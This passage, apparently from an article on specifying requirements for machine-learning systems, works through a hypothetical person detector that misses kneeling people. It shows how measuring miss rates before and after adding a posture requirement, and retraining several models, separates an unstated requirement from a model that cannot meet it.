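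Companies could separate the two explanations by measuring failure rates before and after they fill a gap. Suppose a detector misses 60% of kneeling people and 3% of standing people, and no document mentions posture. The team adds a requirement for kneeling people, collects suitable images and trains several new models, because underspecification means that a single model might do well or badly by chance. If the miss rate for kneeling people falls to about 4%, the missing requirement was the main problem. If it falls only to 35% despite plenty of good images, the detector cannot meet the requirement even after the team has stated it clearly.
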